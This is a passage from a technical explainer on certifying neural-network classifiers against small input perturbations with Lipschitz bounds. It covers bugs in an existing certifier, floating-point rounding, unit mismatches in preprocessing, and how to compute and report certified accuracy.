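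A second fault was in how the code compared logits. The value of GloRo's "not certified" output, ⊥, should be the largest score that any rival could reach relative to the winner, so the code must leave out the winner. But it left out every class whose logit equalled the largest one. If all the logits are 0, no class remains, ⊥ becomes minus infinity, and the code certifies the input for every budget even though it lies exactly on the decision boundary. The code would also wrongly certify logits of 2, 2 and −5 at small budgets, because it would ignore the tied rival and compare the winner only with the third class. Tobler and colleagues used a gradient search to find inputs with all-zero logits for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small grey images of clothing) and CIFAR-10.

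The third fault occurs only with extremely small weights. Calculating an $\ell_2$ norm involves squaring, and the square of such a weight is far below the smallest positive value that float32 can store. For a network with weights of about $\pm 1.2 \times 10^{-38}$ and a pairwise constant of $2.4 \times 10^{-38}$, GloRo therefore computed a constant of 0 and certified every output at every budget.

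These faults barely affected normally trained networks. On three such networks, GloRo's certified fractions were 0.02 to 0.30 percentage points higher than those of a certifier with a proof. The danger is greatest when the person who supplies the weights or the inputs wants a false certificate.

### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks code against a formal specification. The program computes the pairwise constants once per network, then checks the margin condition for each input using only the logits, the budget and these constants.

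The specification requires a positive answer to be correct for every input that produces those logits, in every network for which the constants are valid. Dafny proves this about the program rather than a particular network, so the proof does not get harder as networks grow.

The program stores numbers as exact fractions to avoid rounding errors, and it bounds the norms from above with Gram iteration. Exact fractions would gain digits at every multiplication, so the program cuts each result to 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the removed part. It computes square roots by repeatedly replacing a guess $r$ for $\sqrt{x}$ with $(r + x/r)/2$. Starting from 2, the guesses for $\sqrt{2}$ are 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.41422, all too high. Every approximation therefore makes the constant larger and the radius smaller. For the network with tiny weights, the program returned a constant of $7.3 \times 10^{-12}$,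 which is far larger than necessary but valid.

The certified fraction was 95.74% on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, 83.65% on Fashion MNIST at 0.25 and 46.12% on CIFAR-10 at 0.141. Computing the constants took 17 minutes, 20 minutes and 19 hours respectively, after which each certificate took about 8 milliseconds. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, and its proof assumes a few standard facts about matrices. The proof also assumes that the classifier computes its logits in real arithmetic, which no deployed classifier does.

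### Rounding inside the classifier

In floating point, a network is not a Lipschitz function. Suppose a program adds 1 to its input in float32, where the next number after 1 is about $1 + 1.19 \times 10^{-7}$. An input of $5.9 \times 10^{-8}$ gives exactly 1, while an input of $6.0 \times 10^{-8}$ gives the next number up. The output changes over 100 times as much as the input, although adding 1 in exact arithmetic has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Inputs closer together on either side of the jump give an even larger ratio, so no constant is large enough.

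Lipschitz certificates usually understate the distance to the decision boundary, but this slack does not always absorb rounding error. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) showed this for the Dafny certifier, applied to the same three networks running in float32. Starting from a test image, a search crossed the decision boundary and then narrowed in on it from both sides, looking for a certified point and a differently classified point within the certified distance. It found 30 such pairs for each network, and a separate program confirmed all of them in exact arithmetic. The certified distances were only about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ to $2 \times 10^{-6}$. In float16, which keeps only about three digits, they rose to between $4 \times 10^{-4}$ and $9 \times 10^{-3}$.

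Murray then attacked ordinary test images at budgets of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141, allowing only 8-bit pixel values. Murray found no false certificates, which suggests that rounding matters little for honestly trained float32 networks at such budgets.

An adversary who controls the weights can change that. Murray added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and biases do not affect Lipschitz constants. But float32 numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so adding a million to 0.34 and then subtracting it gives 0.3125. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The Dafny certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images at a budget of 0.3, and the attack found a differently classified image within the budget for 24 of them. Similar changes to the Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10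 networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9% of those issued. These counts are minimums, since the attack may have missed others.

### Subtracting a rounding allowance

Murray's remedy keeps the Lipschitz constant of the ideal network and bounds the rounding separately. Write $\hat g_j(x)$ for the gap between the winner and class $j$ that the running network produces, and $g_j(x)$ for the exact gap. Let $E_x$ be a bound on the difference between the two at $x$, and $E_\varepsilon$ a bound on the difference anywhere within the budget. Then for any perturbed input $x'$,

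$$\hat g_j(x') \ge g_j(x') - E_\varepsilon \ge g_j(x) - L_{cj}\varepsilon - E_\varepsilon \ge \hat g_j(x) - E_x - L_{cj}\varepsilon - E_\varepsilon.$$

The decision is certified if the last expression is positive for every rival $j$. With a gap of 1.2, a pairwise constant of 0.8 and a budget of 1.4, the perturbation can remove up to 1.12 of the gap. The remaining 0.08 is enough to cover a total rounding allowance of 0.06 but not one of 0.10.

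To find the allowances, the certifier bounds how far the running network can drift from the ideal one, layer by layer. If $D_{k-1}$ bounds the drift going into layer $k$, then

$$D_k = \alpha_k D_{k-1} + \beta_k.$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is close to the layer's spectral norm, because the layer amplifies earlier errors as it does any other change, but it is slightly larger. The term $\beta_k$ is the new rounding error, which grows with the size of the numbers going into the layer. For a sum of $n$ products, the relative error is at most about $n \times 2^{-24}$ in float32, or 0.005% for 784 inputs. In float16, the bound for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image is $3072 \times 2^{-11} = 1.5$. The error could then exceed the result, so the certifier issues no certificates. It also checks that no perturbation within the budget can make a number too large to store.

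These worst cases are often pessimistic. Before deployment, a tester can also run the network in float64, which keeps about 16 significant digits, and measure how much the float32 values differ from the float64 values on each input and how large they become. The certifier uses these measurements, plus a bound on the float64 run's own error, to reduce the allowances.

Murray compared his certifier with ERAN, to his knowledge the only other public verifier that accounts for floating-point execution and has been shown to work on networks of this size. ERAN bounds each unit above and below by linear functions of the previous layer. As supplied, its float32 mode certified almost nothing on four of the five image networks tested. Murray therefore ran ERAN's analysis in float64 and allowed for float32 rounding in multiplications but not in additions, which favours ERAN. The table gives certified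 accuracy and the time per image. EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, appears in two versions, with 62 and 47 classes. The figures for Murray's certifier include the float64 measurements.

| Network | Murray, real arithmetic | Murray, float32 | ERAN, real arithmetic | ERAN, float32 | Time, Murray / ERAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% | 5 / 92 ms |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% | 9 / 204 ms |
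| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% | 14 / 172 ms |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% | 8 / 142 ms |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% | 16 / 547 ms |

Murray's certifier ran on a laptop processor and ERAN on a data-centre graphics card. ERAN also had an easier task, because it works with the $\ell_\infty$ norm and Murray gave it a region that fits inside the $\ell_2$ ball. But all five networks had been trained to have large Lipschitz certificates, so the comparison is weak evidence about networks trained in other ways.

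Rounding affected CIFAR-10 the most. Without the float64 measurements, its certified accuracy would have been only 16.96%. Rounding error grows with the size of the input, while the gap needed to withstand a perturbation grows with the budget. CIFAR-10 images have more pixels and a larger norm (about 29, compared with 11) than the images for the 62-class EMNIST network, and the CIFAR-10 budget is smaller. On average, the rounding allowance was 1.09 times the perturbation allowance for CIFAR-10 and 0.08 times for the EMNIST network, which has the same hidden layers.

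Murray also ran Gram iteration in float64 and added a bound on its rounding error. Computing the norms for the CIFAR-10 network then took 19.5 seconds instead of many hours, and the bounds agreed with the exact calculation to about ten digits. The certifier rejected all the false certificates the two searches had found, and it certified nothing on the networks with huge biases.

The proof assistant Rocq has checked the theory, but not the Python program that implements it. The theory also assumes a standard form of rounding that not every system follows. TensorFlow, for instance, replaces extremely small float32 results with zero. Murray gives larger error terms for this case but has not checked them in Rocq. The theory does not yet cover the special arithmetic of some AI chips.

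### Errors in the set-up

A correct certifier gives a false result if its inputs do not match the claim. One common mismatch is in the units of the perturbation. Many image pipelines subtract a mean from each pixel and divide by a standard deviation before passing the image to the network. Subtracting the mean does not change distances, but dividing by a standard deviation of 0.25 multiplies them by 4. By the composition rule, a network with $L = 1$ then has a constant of 4 in pixel units. A margin of 1.2 gives a radius of 0.85 in the network's units, but only 0.21 in pixel units. Reporting 0.85 as a pixel radius would overstate the guarantee fourfold.

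Dividing the colour channels by standard deviations of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.5 can multiply the $\ell_2$ norm of a change by up to $1/0.2 = 5$. Doubling an image's width and height by repeating each pixel turns one changed pixel into four, which doubles the $\ell_2$ norm of the change. A step that rounds its input, such as conversion to 8-bit pixels, has no Lipschitz constant, so the certificate has to cover only the steps after it or account for the rounding separately.

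A budget can be in scaled units if the report states the scaling. One of Murray's networks classifies particle collisions from 28 measurements, and its stated budget is 0.1 standard deviations of each measurement. A physicist who took the 0.1 to be in the original units would misjudge the budget by a different factor for each measurement.

Another mismatch is to take the margin after the softmax and divide it by a constant computed for the logits. For the logits 4.1, 2.6 and −0.3, the correct radius with $L = 1$ is 1.06. The two largest softmax probabilities differ by only 0.63, so using them as the margin gives a radius of 0.45. This radius is still valid, because the gap between two ordinary softmax probabilities is never more than half the gap between their logits, but it is much too small.

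Computing the radius from softmax probabilities instead of logits can give a false certificate when the softmax uses a temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax is applied. Suppose a network with $L = 1$ has logits of 0.2 and 0, and the temperature is 0.05. The probabilities are 0.982 and 0.018, and their gap of 0.964 gives a radius of 0.68, while the correct radius from the logits is 0.14. If a system returns only probabilities, multiplying the difference between their logarithms by the temperature recovers the logit gap. This fails when the smaller probability has been rounded to 0, because its logarithm is then minus infinity.

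### Attacking the certificates

An attack can expose faults that a code review missed. If a deterministic method certifies a prediction out to some radius, a single input within that radius that is classified differently proves the certificate wrong. The same test is not conclusive for randomized smoothing, because its certificates are allowed to fail with a small probability.

The attack must satisfy the same constraints as the certificate. Murray attacked the CIFAR-10 network at a distance of $\varepsilon(1 - 10^{-5})$ so that rounding would not push a candidate beyond $\varepsilon$. A candidate counted only if the running float32 network gave it a different class and its exact distance from the original was at most $\varepsilon$.

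A failed attack is much weaker evidence. If the boundary is three times as far away as the correct radius, a certifier could double the radius and no attack within it would succeed. Testing the code on networks whose correct radius equals the distance to the boundary, such as a linear classifier, is therefore useful. In GloRo's example with logits $10^{-5}x$ and $-10^{-5}x$, the decision at $x = 1$ changes as soon as $x$ falls by more than 1, but the faulty certifier gives a radius of 1.06. Lowering $x$ by 1.03 exposes an error that a search around typical images might miss.

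A tester can combine these checks as follows:

1. State the budget in the units of the original input, include every preprocessing step in $L$, and take the margins from the logits.
2. Bound $L$ from above, with a method that cannot return an underestimate, and round every intermediate result upwards.
3. Subtract a rounding allowance from every gap, for the number format and hardware that will run the classifier.
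4. Attack certified inputs just inside their radius, on the deployed network and on small networks with known boundaries. Check the distance of each success in exact arithmetic.
5. Treat one confirmed success as proof of a bug, and withdraw all the certificates until someone has found and fixed it.

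## Computing the certified fraction and reporting it across budgets

With a valid Lipschitz constant and code that applies it correctly, computing a certified fraction takes one forward pass per test input and some counting:

1. Compute the constant $L$, or the pairwise constants, once for the whole network.
2. Run each test input through the network and record the predicted class and its lead over every other class.
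3. Subtract the rounding allowance from each lead and convert the leads into a certified radius. With one global $\ell_2$ constant the radius is $m(x)/(\sqrt{2}\,L)$, and with pairwise constants it is the smallest ratio of lead to constant.
4. For each budget $\varepsilon$, count the inputs whose radius is greater than $\varepsilon$ and divide by the number of test inputs.

Write $r_i$ for the radius of test input $x_i$, $y_i$ for its correct class, $f(x_i)$ for the predicted class and $N$ for the number of test inputs. The certified fraction and the certified accuracy are then

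$$\text{CF}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{r_i > \varepsilon\}, \qquad \text{CA}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{r_i > \varepsilon \text{ and } f(x_i) = y_i\},$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The certified radii do not depend on the budget, so a tester who stores them can compute the certified fraction for any budget without running the network again. A program that records only whether each input passes at one budget gives the certified fraction for that budget alone. A verifier such as Marabou has to start a new proof for each budget.

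Both curves can only fall as the budget grows, because an input with a radius above 0.3 also has a radius above 0.2.

### Ten inputs

Suppose a network with $L = 1$ in the $\ell_2$ norm classifies ten test inputs. It gets nine right, with margins of 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 and 1.20, and one wrong, with a margin of 0.80. Papers on Lipschitz certificates for small images usually report budgets of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. An input is certified at a given budget if its margin exceeds $\sqrt{2}$ times that budget.

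| Budget | Required margin | Certified inputs | Certified fraction | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 90% |
| 36/255 | 0.20 | 8 | 80% | 70% |
| 72/255 | 0.40 | 6 | 60% | 50% |
| 108/255 | 0.60 | 4 | 40% | 30% |

Between these budgets, the certified fraction drops in steps of ten percentage points, one at each input's radius. The misclassified input has a radius of $0.80/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.57$, so the certified fraction is ten points above the certified accuracy up to that budget and equal to it at larger budgets.

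If a report gives only the certified fraction and the ordinary accuracy, a reader can still bound the certified accuracy, which is lowest when every misclassified input has a certificate and highest when none does. With a certified fraction of 80% and an ordinary accuracy of 90%, for example, the certified accuracy is between 70% and 80%.

### Which inputs go in the denominator

Brau and colleagues write that the literature uses the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified. The denominator is the whole test set, so an input counts as a failure if it is misclassified or lacks a certificate. Some classifiers can also abstain, and *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) counts abstentions as failures too.

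Dividing instead by the number of correctly classified inputs, or by the number of certified inputs, gives a higher figure for the same ten inputs.

| Inputs that are correct and certified, as a share of | 0 | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten inputs | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| The correct inputs | 100% | 78% | 56% | 33% | 22% |
| The certified inputs | 90% | 88% | 83% | 75% | 100% |

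Three checks can reveal a changed denominator. Certified accuracy at a budget of 0 must equal the ordinary accuracy, barring exact ties, but the second row has 100%. Certified accuracy also can't rise with the budget, but the last row rises between 108/255 and 0.6. Finally, certified accuracy times the number of test inputs must be a whole number, up to rounding, but 78% of ten inputs is 7.8. Multiplying a share of the correct inputs by the ordinary accuracy converts it back to certified accuracy, so 78% becomes 70% when the ordinary accuracy is 90%.

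A percentage computed over only the certified inputs can be useful if the report also gives the number of certified inputs. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) certifies predicted angles and counts a prediction as correct if it is close enough to the true angle. It reports an "absolute" certified accuracy over the whole test set and a "conditional" one that measures how reliable the certified predictions are. At the largest radius, 0.25, the certified predictions are off by 1.94° on average, but they make up only 5% of the data.

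Mixed denominators also occur within a single table. In *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026), one column gives the fraction of inputs with a positive radius, and the others give the fraction classified correctly with a radius above each budget. Subtracting the second column from the first would therefore count certified errors as inputs lost to the larger budget. *RRISE* (2026), which estimates smoothing radii with a second model, reports certified accuracy on the full test set but plots the distribution of radii only for certified inputs.

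The definition of the radius may determine how wrong predictions are counted. Liang (2025), in *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, sets the radius to 0 for every misclassified input, so counting radii above the budget gives certified accuracy. The comparison must be strict, because otherwise every error would count as certified at a budget of 0. The formula for certified accuracy in *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* (2025) counts radii above the budget and has no separate condition for correctness, so its meaning depends on the radius assigned to wrong predictions.

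### Reading published curves

LipNeXt, a network by Hu and colleagues that keeps its weights orthogonal during training, has some of the highest certified accuracies obtained from Lipschitz bounds. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for three sizes of LipNeXt and for two earlier 1-Lipschitz networks, AOL and BRONet. Some of the networks were also trained on images from a generative model.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
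|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
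| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without generated images, the best network depends on the budget. The 256-million-parameter LipNeXt leads its smaller version by two points at 36/255 but trails it by 2.6 points at 108/255. AOL, an older method, has by far the lowest ordinary accuracy of the four and the highest certified accuracy at 108/255. Hu and colleagues point out that this comes with lower accuracy everywhere else. AOL ranks last at 36/255, so a paper that reported only one of these two budgets would rank it either last or first.

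Differences between the entries in a row show how the certified radii are distributed. For the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt without generated images, 11.8% of the test images are classified correctly but lack a certificate at 36/255, and another 14.4% have a radius between 36/255 and 72/255. At 108/255, AOL certifies 68% of its correct predictions, while this LipNeXt certifies 51%.

Training with generated images raised the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt by 6.0 points at 36/255 and by 11.6 points at 108/255. These gains are larger than most of the differences between architectures, so if we ignore the training data when comparing networks, we can mistake the effect of the images for an advantage of the architecture. When both models are trained with generated images, this LipNeXt leads BRONet by only 0.4 points at 108/255, with almost four times as many parameters.

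On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the 512-million-parameter LipNeXt trained with generated images has an accuracy of 63.6% and certified accuracies of 55.2%, 39.2% and 28.3% at the three budgets. The 256-million-parameter version reaches 27.5% at 108/255, slightly below two earlier methods. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger images and 200 classes, the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt trained without generated images has certified accuracies of 35.0%, 25.9% and 18.0%, compared with previous bests of 29.0%, 19.0% and 13.4%.

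As of October 2026, no later Lipschitz certificate appears to have beaten LipNeXt's best figures on these data sets.

### Points from separate models

ImageNet is a much harder set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Hu and colleagues report two budgets for it: 36/255, which is usual for Lipschitz certificates, and 1, which is usual for randomized smoothing. Because the two budgets are far apart, they trained a separate two-billion-parameter network for each, with a maximum training radius of 1.5 times the test budget.

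| Network trained for a budget of | Accuracy | Certified accuracy at that budget |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Joining 41.2% and 22.4% with a line would produce a curve that neither network has. The first network certifies 41.2% at 36/255, but its figure at 1 is unknown and could be close to zero. The second network's figure at 36/255 is between 22.4% and 41.0%, because certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows. Running both networks and using the answer with the larger certified radius would not make the combined curve valid. A perturbation could change which network answers, so the combination would need its own certificate.

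The best result at each budget is still informative for judging what a training method can achieve. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, recommend reporting it for smoothed classifiers, whose noise level $\sigma$ trades accuracy at small budgets for accuracy at large ones. This matches the situation of a developer who first fixes a budget and then builds the best classifier for it. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* instead uses the noise level with the largest area under its curve for each method, so each curve describes a single classifier.

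Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 figures for ordinary training with Gaussian noise show that one such line can combine results from different classifiers. At a budget of 0, the best of the three noise levels is $\sigma = 0.25$, with a certified fraction of 81.3%. At a budget of 1, that classifier's certified fraction is 0%, and the best figure, 23.8%, comes from $\sigma = 1$, which has only 51.5% at budget 0. The zero is partly due to the certification method, which uses a finite number of noisy copies and so cannot certify a radius above about 0.95 for $\sigma = 0.25$.

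On ImageNet at a budget of 1, the best smoothed classifier in Sun and colleagues' comparison has a certified accuracy of 44.0%, nearly twice LipNeXt's 22.4%. On CIFAR-10, the best smoothed classifier has 59.3% at a budget of 0.5. LipNeXt's highest figure at the smaller budget of 108/255 is 55.8%, and its certified accuracy can't be higher at 0.5. The smoothed certificates hold only with high probability, so the two kinds of figure should be labelled differently.

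Hu and colleagues claim gains over earlier Lipschitz networks of 8 points at a budget of 1 and 3 points at 36/255. The 8-point gain compares their two-billion-parameter network with one of 51 million parameters. The 3-point gain shrinks to half a point against BRONet trained with generated images, which reached 40.7%, though LipNeXt used no generated images on ImageNet. The ImageNet figures in the paper's study of network size are higher because it uses only 400 of the 1,000 classes, which makes classification easier. At a budget of 1, the one-billion-parameter network certifies 30.0% on those classes and 21.1% on the full set.

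### What a budget means in pixels

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an $\ell_2$ budget covers every $\ell_\infty$ change up to that budget divided by $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$. An $\ell_2$ budget of 36/255 therefore covers every $\ell_\infty$ change only up to about 0.65/255, which is less than one step on the image's 8-bit scale. It also covers one-step changes to any 1,296 of the values, or a 36-step change to a single value. An $\ell_2$ budget of 108/255 covers every $\ell_\infty$ change only up to about 1.95/255. Covering an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, a common choice in tests with attacks, would take an $\ell_2$ budget of about 1.74.

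The conversion depends on image size. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a usual size for ImageNet, has 150,528 values, so an $\ell_2$ budget of 1 covers an $\ell_\infty$ change of about 0.66/255. This is about the same change per value as a budget of 36/255 covers on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a budget of 36/255 covers less than a tenth of a 1/255 step per value. Certified accuracies at the same $\ell_2$ budget on the two data sets therefore refer to quite different changes to the image.

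*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* certifies $\ell_2$ radii for measurements of network traffic, but the attack it considers may change each measurement by up to 0.05. Over the measurements that the certificate covers, such an attack has an $\ell_2$ norm of at most 0.19 to 0.26, depending on the data set. The paper acknowledges that its certified radii of 0.05 and 0.15 do not cover the attack in full. It then reports the fraction of samples whose radius exceeds this bound, which is the fraction certified against the attack on those measurements.

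Some inputs have no natural unit. *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* certifies classifiers that operate on learned vectors, whose scale depends on the training. It divides the average radius by the noise level $\sigma$ to make results comparable. Converting this ratio into the size of a permitted change in the original data still requires a separate link between the data and the vectors.

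### How much a test set can settle

A certificate holds for its own input, but certified accuracy on a test set only estimates the share of new inputs of the same kind that would be correct and certified. If a fraction $p$ of $N$ randomly drawn inputs are correct and certified, the estimate has a standard error, or typical sampling error, of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. For LipNeXt's 73.2% on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, this is 0.44 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 72.3% to 74.1%. Smoothing papers usually test at most 1,000 images, and with that many the interval would extend 2.7 points on either side. In the ten-input example, the 95% interval for the 50% at 72/255 runs from 19% to 81%.

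Comparing two networks on the same images is more precise than these intervals suggest, because images that both or neither certify don't affect the difference. When trained without generated images, the smaller LipNeXt beats the larger by 0.4 points at 72/255, or 40 images. If the two networks disagreed on 1,000 images, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$ images, so this lead would be weak evidence that the smaller network is better. The 2.0-point difference at 36/255 is 200 images, which is much harder to attribute to the choice of test images. Counting the disagreements requires the per-image radii for both networks.

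Certified accuracy varies between training runs, and a larger test set can't remove that variation. Sun and colleagues' tables contain two sets of figures for Gaussian training on CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.5$, probably from different runs or settings. At a budget of 0.25, the certified accuracy is 57.6% in one set and 54.9% in the other. This 2.7-point gap is larger than many reported improvements, so one trained network per method is weak evidence for a small gain.

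With randomized smoothing, false certificates add to the error. At a failure probability of 0.1%, a test on 10,000 images could include up to ten of them on average. Liang therefore distinguishes the smoothed classifier's actual certified accuracy on the test set from the estimate based on noisy copies, and suggests a one-sided confidence interval for the actual value. Ten images are a tenth of a percentage point, so the size of the test set usually affects the error more. Using fewer noisy copies also lowers the whole certified accuracy curve. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) observes that the drop at a particular radius depends on the model and the data, and derives a general formula only for the average drop over all radii.

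### Results by class

Overall certified accuracy can hide a class whose certified accuracy is zero. Suppose the ten example inputs are five cats and five dogs. The cats have margins of 0.45, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 and 1.20. Four dogs have margins of 0.10, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35, and the fifth is the misclassified input, which the network classifies as a cat with a margin of 0.80. At 72/255, certified accuracy is 50% overall, 100% for cats and 0% for dogs.

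Grouping by predicted class is misleading here because all six inputs that the network labels "cat" have certificates at 72/255, including the dog. The tester should therefore group by correct class when reporting certified accuracy. Grouping by predicted class is useful for other questions, such as how often an answer of "cat" comes with a certificate when the correct class is unknown.

Figures by class also let a reader adjust for a different mix of inputs. The same network would have a certified accuracy of about 90% if nine out of ten photographs in use were cats, and 0% if all of them were dogs.

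Sampling error is larger for smaller groups. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class and CIFAR-100 only 100, so a certified accuracy of 44% in one CIFAR-100 class has a standard error of about 5 points. Even if the true accuracy were 44% in every class, the lowest of the 100 measured accuracies would typically be about 12 points below that by chance. A low result for one class is therefore a reason to test more images of that class before concluding that the network does worse on it.

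### The average certified radius

Papers on randomized smoothing often summarize a certified accuracy curve by the *average certified radius*, the mean radius over all inputs, counting misclassified inputs as 0. This equals the area under the curve. In the ten-input example, the margins of the correct inputs add up to 4.60, so the average is $4.60/(10\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.33$. The input with a margin of 1.20 contributes more than a quarter of it, and the inputs with margins of 0.10 and 0.15 together contribute about a twentieth. ACR usually stands for this average, but *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* uses it for absolute certified accuracy.

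Sun and colleagues argue that the field should stop using the average certified radius. They first prove that a classifier that always returns the same class can have an arbitrarily large average, given enough noisy copies of each input. Each additional copy raises the maximum radius, and every input in the chosen class reaches that maximum.

In their example there are two equally common classes and $\sigma = 1$. The trivial classifier is right on half the inputs. A second classifier gets every input right, and its base classifier gives the correct answer on 90% of the noisy copies. The average radii depend on the number of copies:

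| Noisy copies | Trivial classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking reverses twice, and beyond 200 copies the trivial classifier always ranks first. The second classifier's radius can never exceed $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$, while the trivial classifier's radius keeps growing. The certified accuracy curves make the choice clear, because with many copies the second classifier has a certified accuracy of 100% at a budget of 1 and 0% at 1.5, while the trivial one has 50% at both.

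The second objection is that the average favors improvements on easy inputs over improvements on hard ones. The radius depends on $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which is very steep when $p_A$, the share of noisy copies with the winning label, is close to 1. Raising $p_A$ from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy input adds as much radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. Improving a hard input adds nothing to the average while its $p_A$ stays below 0.5.

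Sun and colleagues tested whether this bias had affected research. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.5$, Gaussian training had an average certified radius of 0.562 and an accuracy of 68.7% at a budget of 0. More elaborate methods had average radii of up to 0.757, but all were less accurate than Gaussian training at that budget. Sun and colleagues then designed a training method that discards hard training inputs and concentrates on easy ones. It had the highest average radius at all three noise levels on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet it reproduced 85% to 97% of the gain that the best earlier methods had made over Gaussian training. They also surveyed 13 papers at leading conferences and found that seven claimed the best result based on the average radius alone, without being better at every radius.

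The elaborate methods still help at large budgets. At a budget of 1, the method that discards hard inputs has a certified accuracy of 38.9%, against 23.7% for Gaussian training with the same noise, and Sun and colleagues agree that the field has made real progress at large radii. At a budget of 0, however, the method is 9.4 points less accurate than Gaussian training, which the average does not show.

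The average has the first defect for Lipschitz certificates too. A network that always returns a logit of 100 for the first class and 0 for nine others satisfies $L = 1$ and has a radius of about 71 everywhere. On ten equally common classes its average radius is 7.1, far above the 0.33 in the example, but its accuracy is only 10%. The second defect is milder because a Lipschitz radius is proportional to the margin and does not rise steeply near certainty. Large margins still dominate the average, which includes radii far beyond any budget that matters in the application.

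When the number of noisy copies and the failure probability are fixed, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting certified accuracy at several radii. When these settings vary, they recommend reporting the distribution of $p_A$ estimated from many copies, since a classifier with a larger share of inputs above every threshold from 0.5 to 1 is better whatever the settings. For a Lipschitz certificate, the counterpart is the distribution of radii, which the certified accuracy curve already contains. Nobody appears to have published a reply defending the average certified radius, but papers still use it, which does little harm when they also report the full curve. *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* reports the average alongside certified accuracy, and *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* analyses how it falls with fewer noisy copies.

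### What a report has to state

A reader can check and compare a certified fraction if the report gives:

- the test set, the number of inputs and classes in it, and how the tester chose any subset;
- the exact classifier, including its size, whether it trained on additional or generated data, and which budget it trained for;
- the norm, the scale of the input values and every preprocessing step that the certificate covers;
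- the Lipschitz constant, the method behind it, whether it is global or pairwise, and the rounding allowance, or for smoothing the noise level, the number of copies and the failure probability;
- the ordinary accuracy, the certified accuracy and the certified fraction at several budgets, all as shares of the whole test set;
- a separate curve for each trained model, with a clear label on any line that takes the best of several;
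- confidence intervals, results from repeated training runs where the claim is a small improvement, and results by correct class;
- a file with the predicted class, correct class and certified radius of every test input, from which anyone can recompute the curves and compare two classifiers image by image.

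## Why inputs that fail the condition may still be safe

An input that fails the margin condition may still have a stable decision, which the calculation has failed to prove. If a network has a certified fraction of 60%, the other 40% of inputs include some with stable decisions and some with unstable ones. The share with stable decisions depends on how far the calculation overstates the possible loss of margin.

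### Layers that stretch different directions

The layer product multiplies the largest amplification of each layer, as if a single change to the input could receive all of them. Take a network of two layers with no activation in between:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad BA = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

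The first layer shrinks the second coordinate tenfold, and the second layer shrinks the first coordinate tenfold. Each layer has a spectral norm of 1, so the product of the norms is 1. But together the layers shrink every change tenfold, so the smallest valid Lipschitz constant is 0.1.

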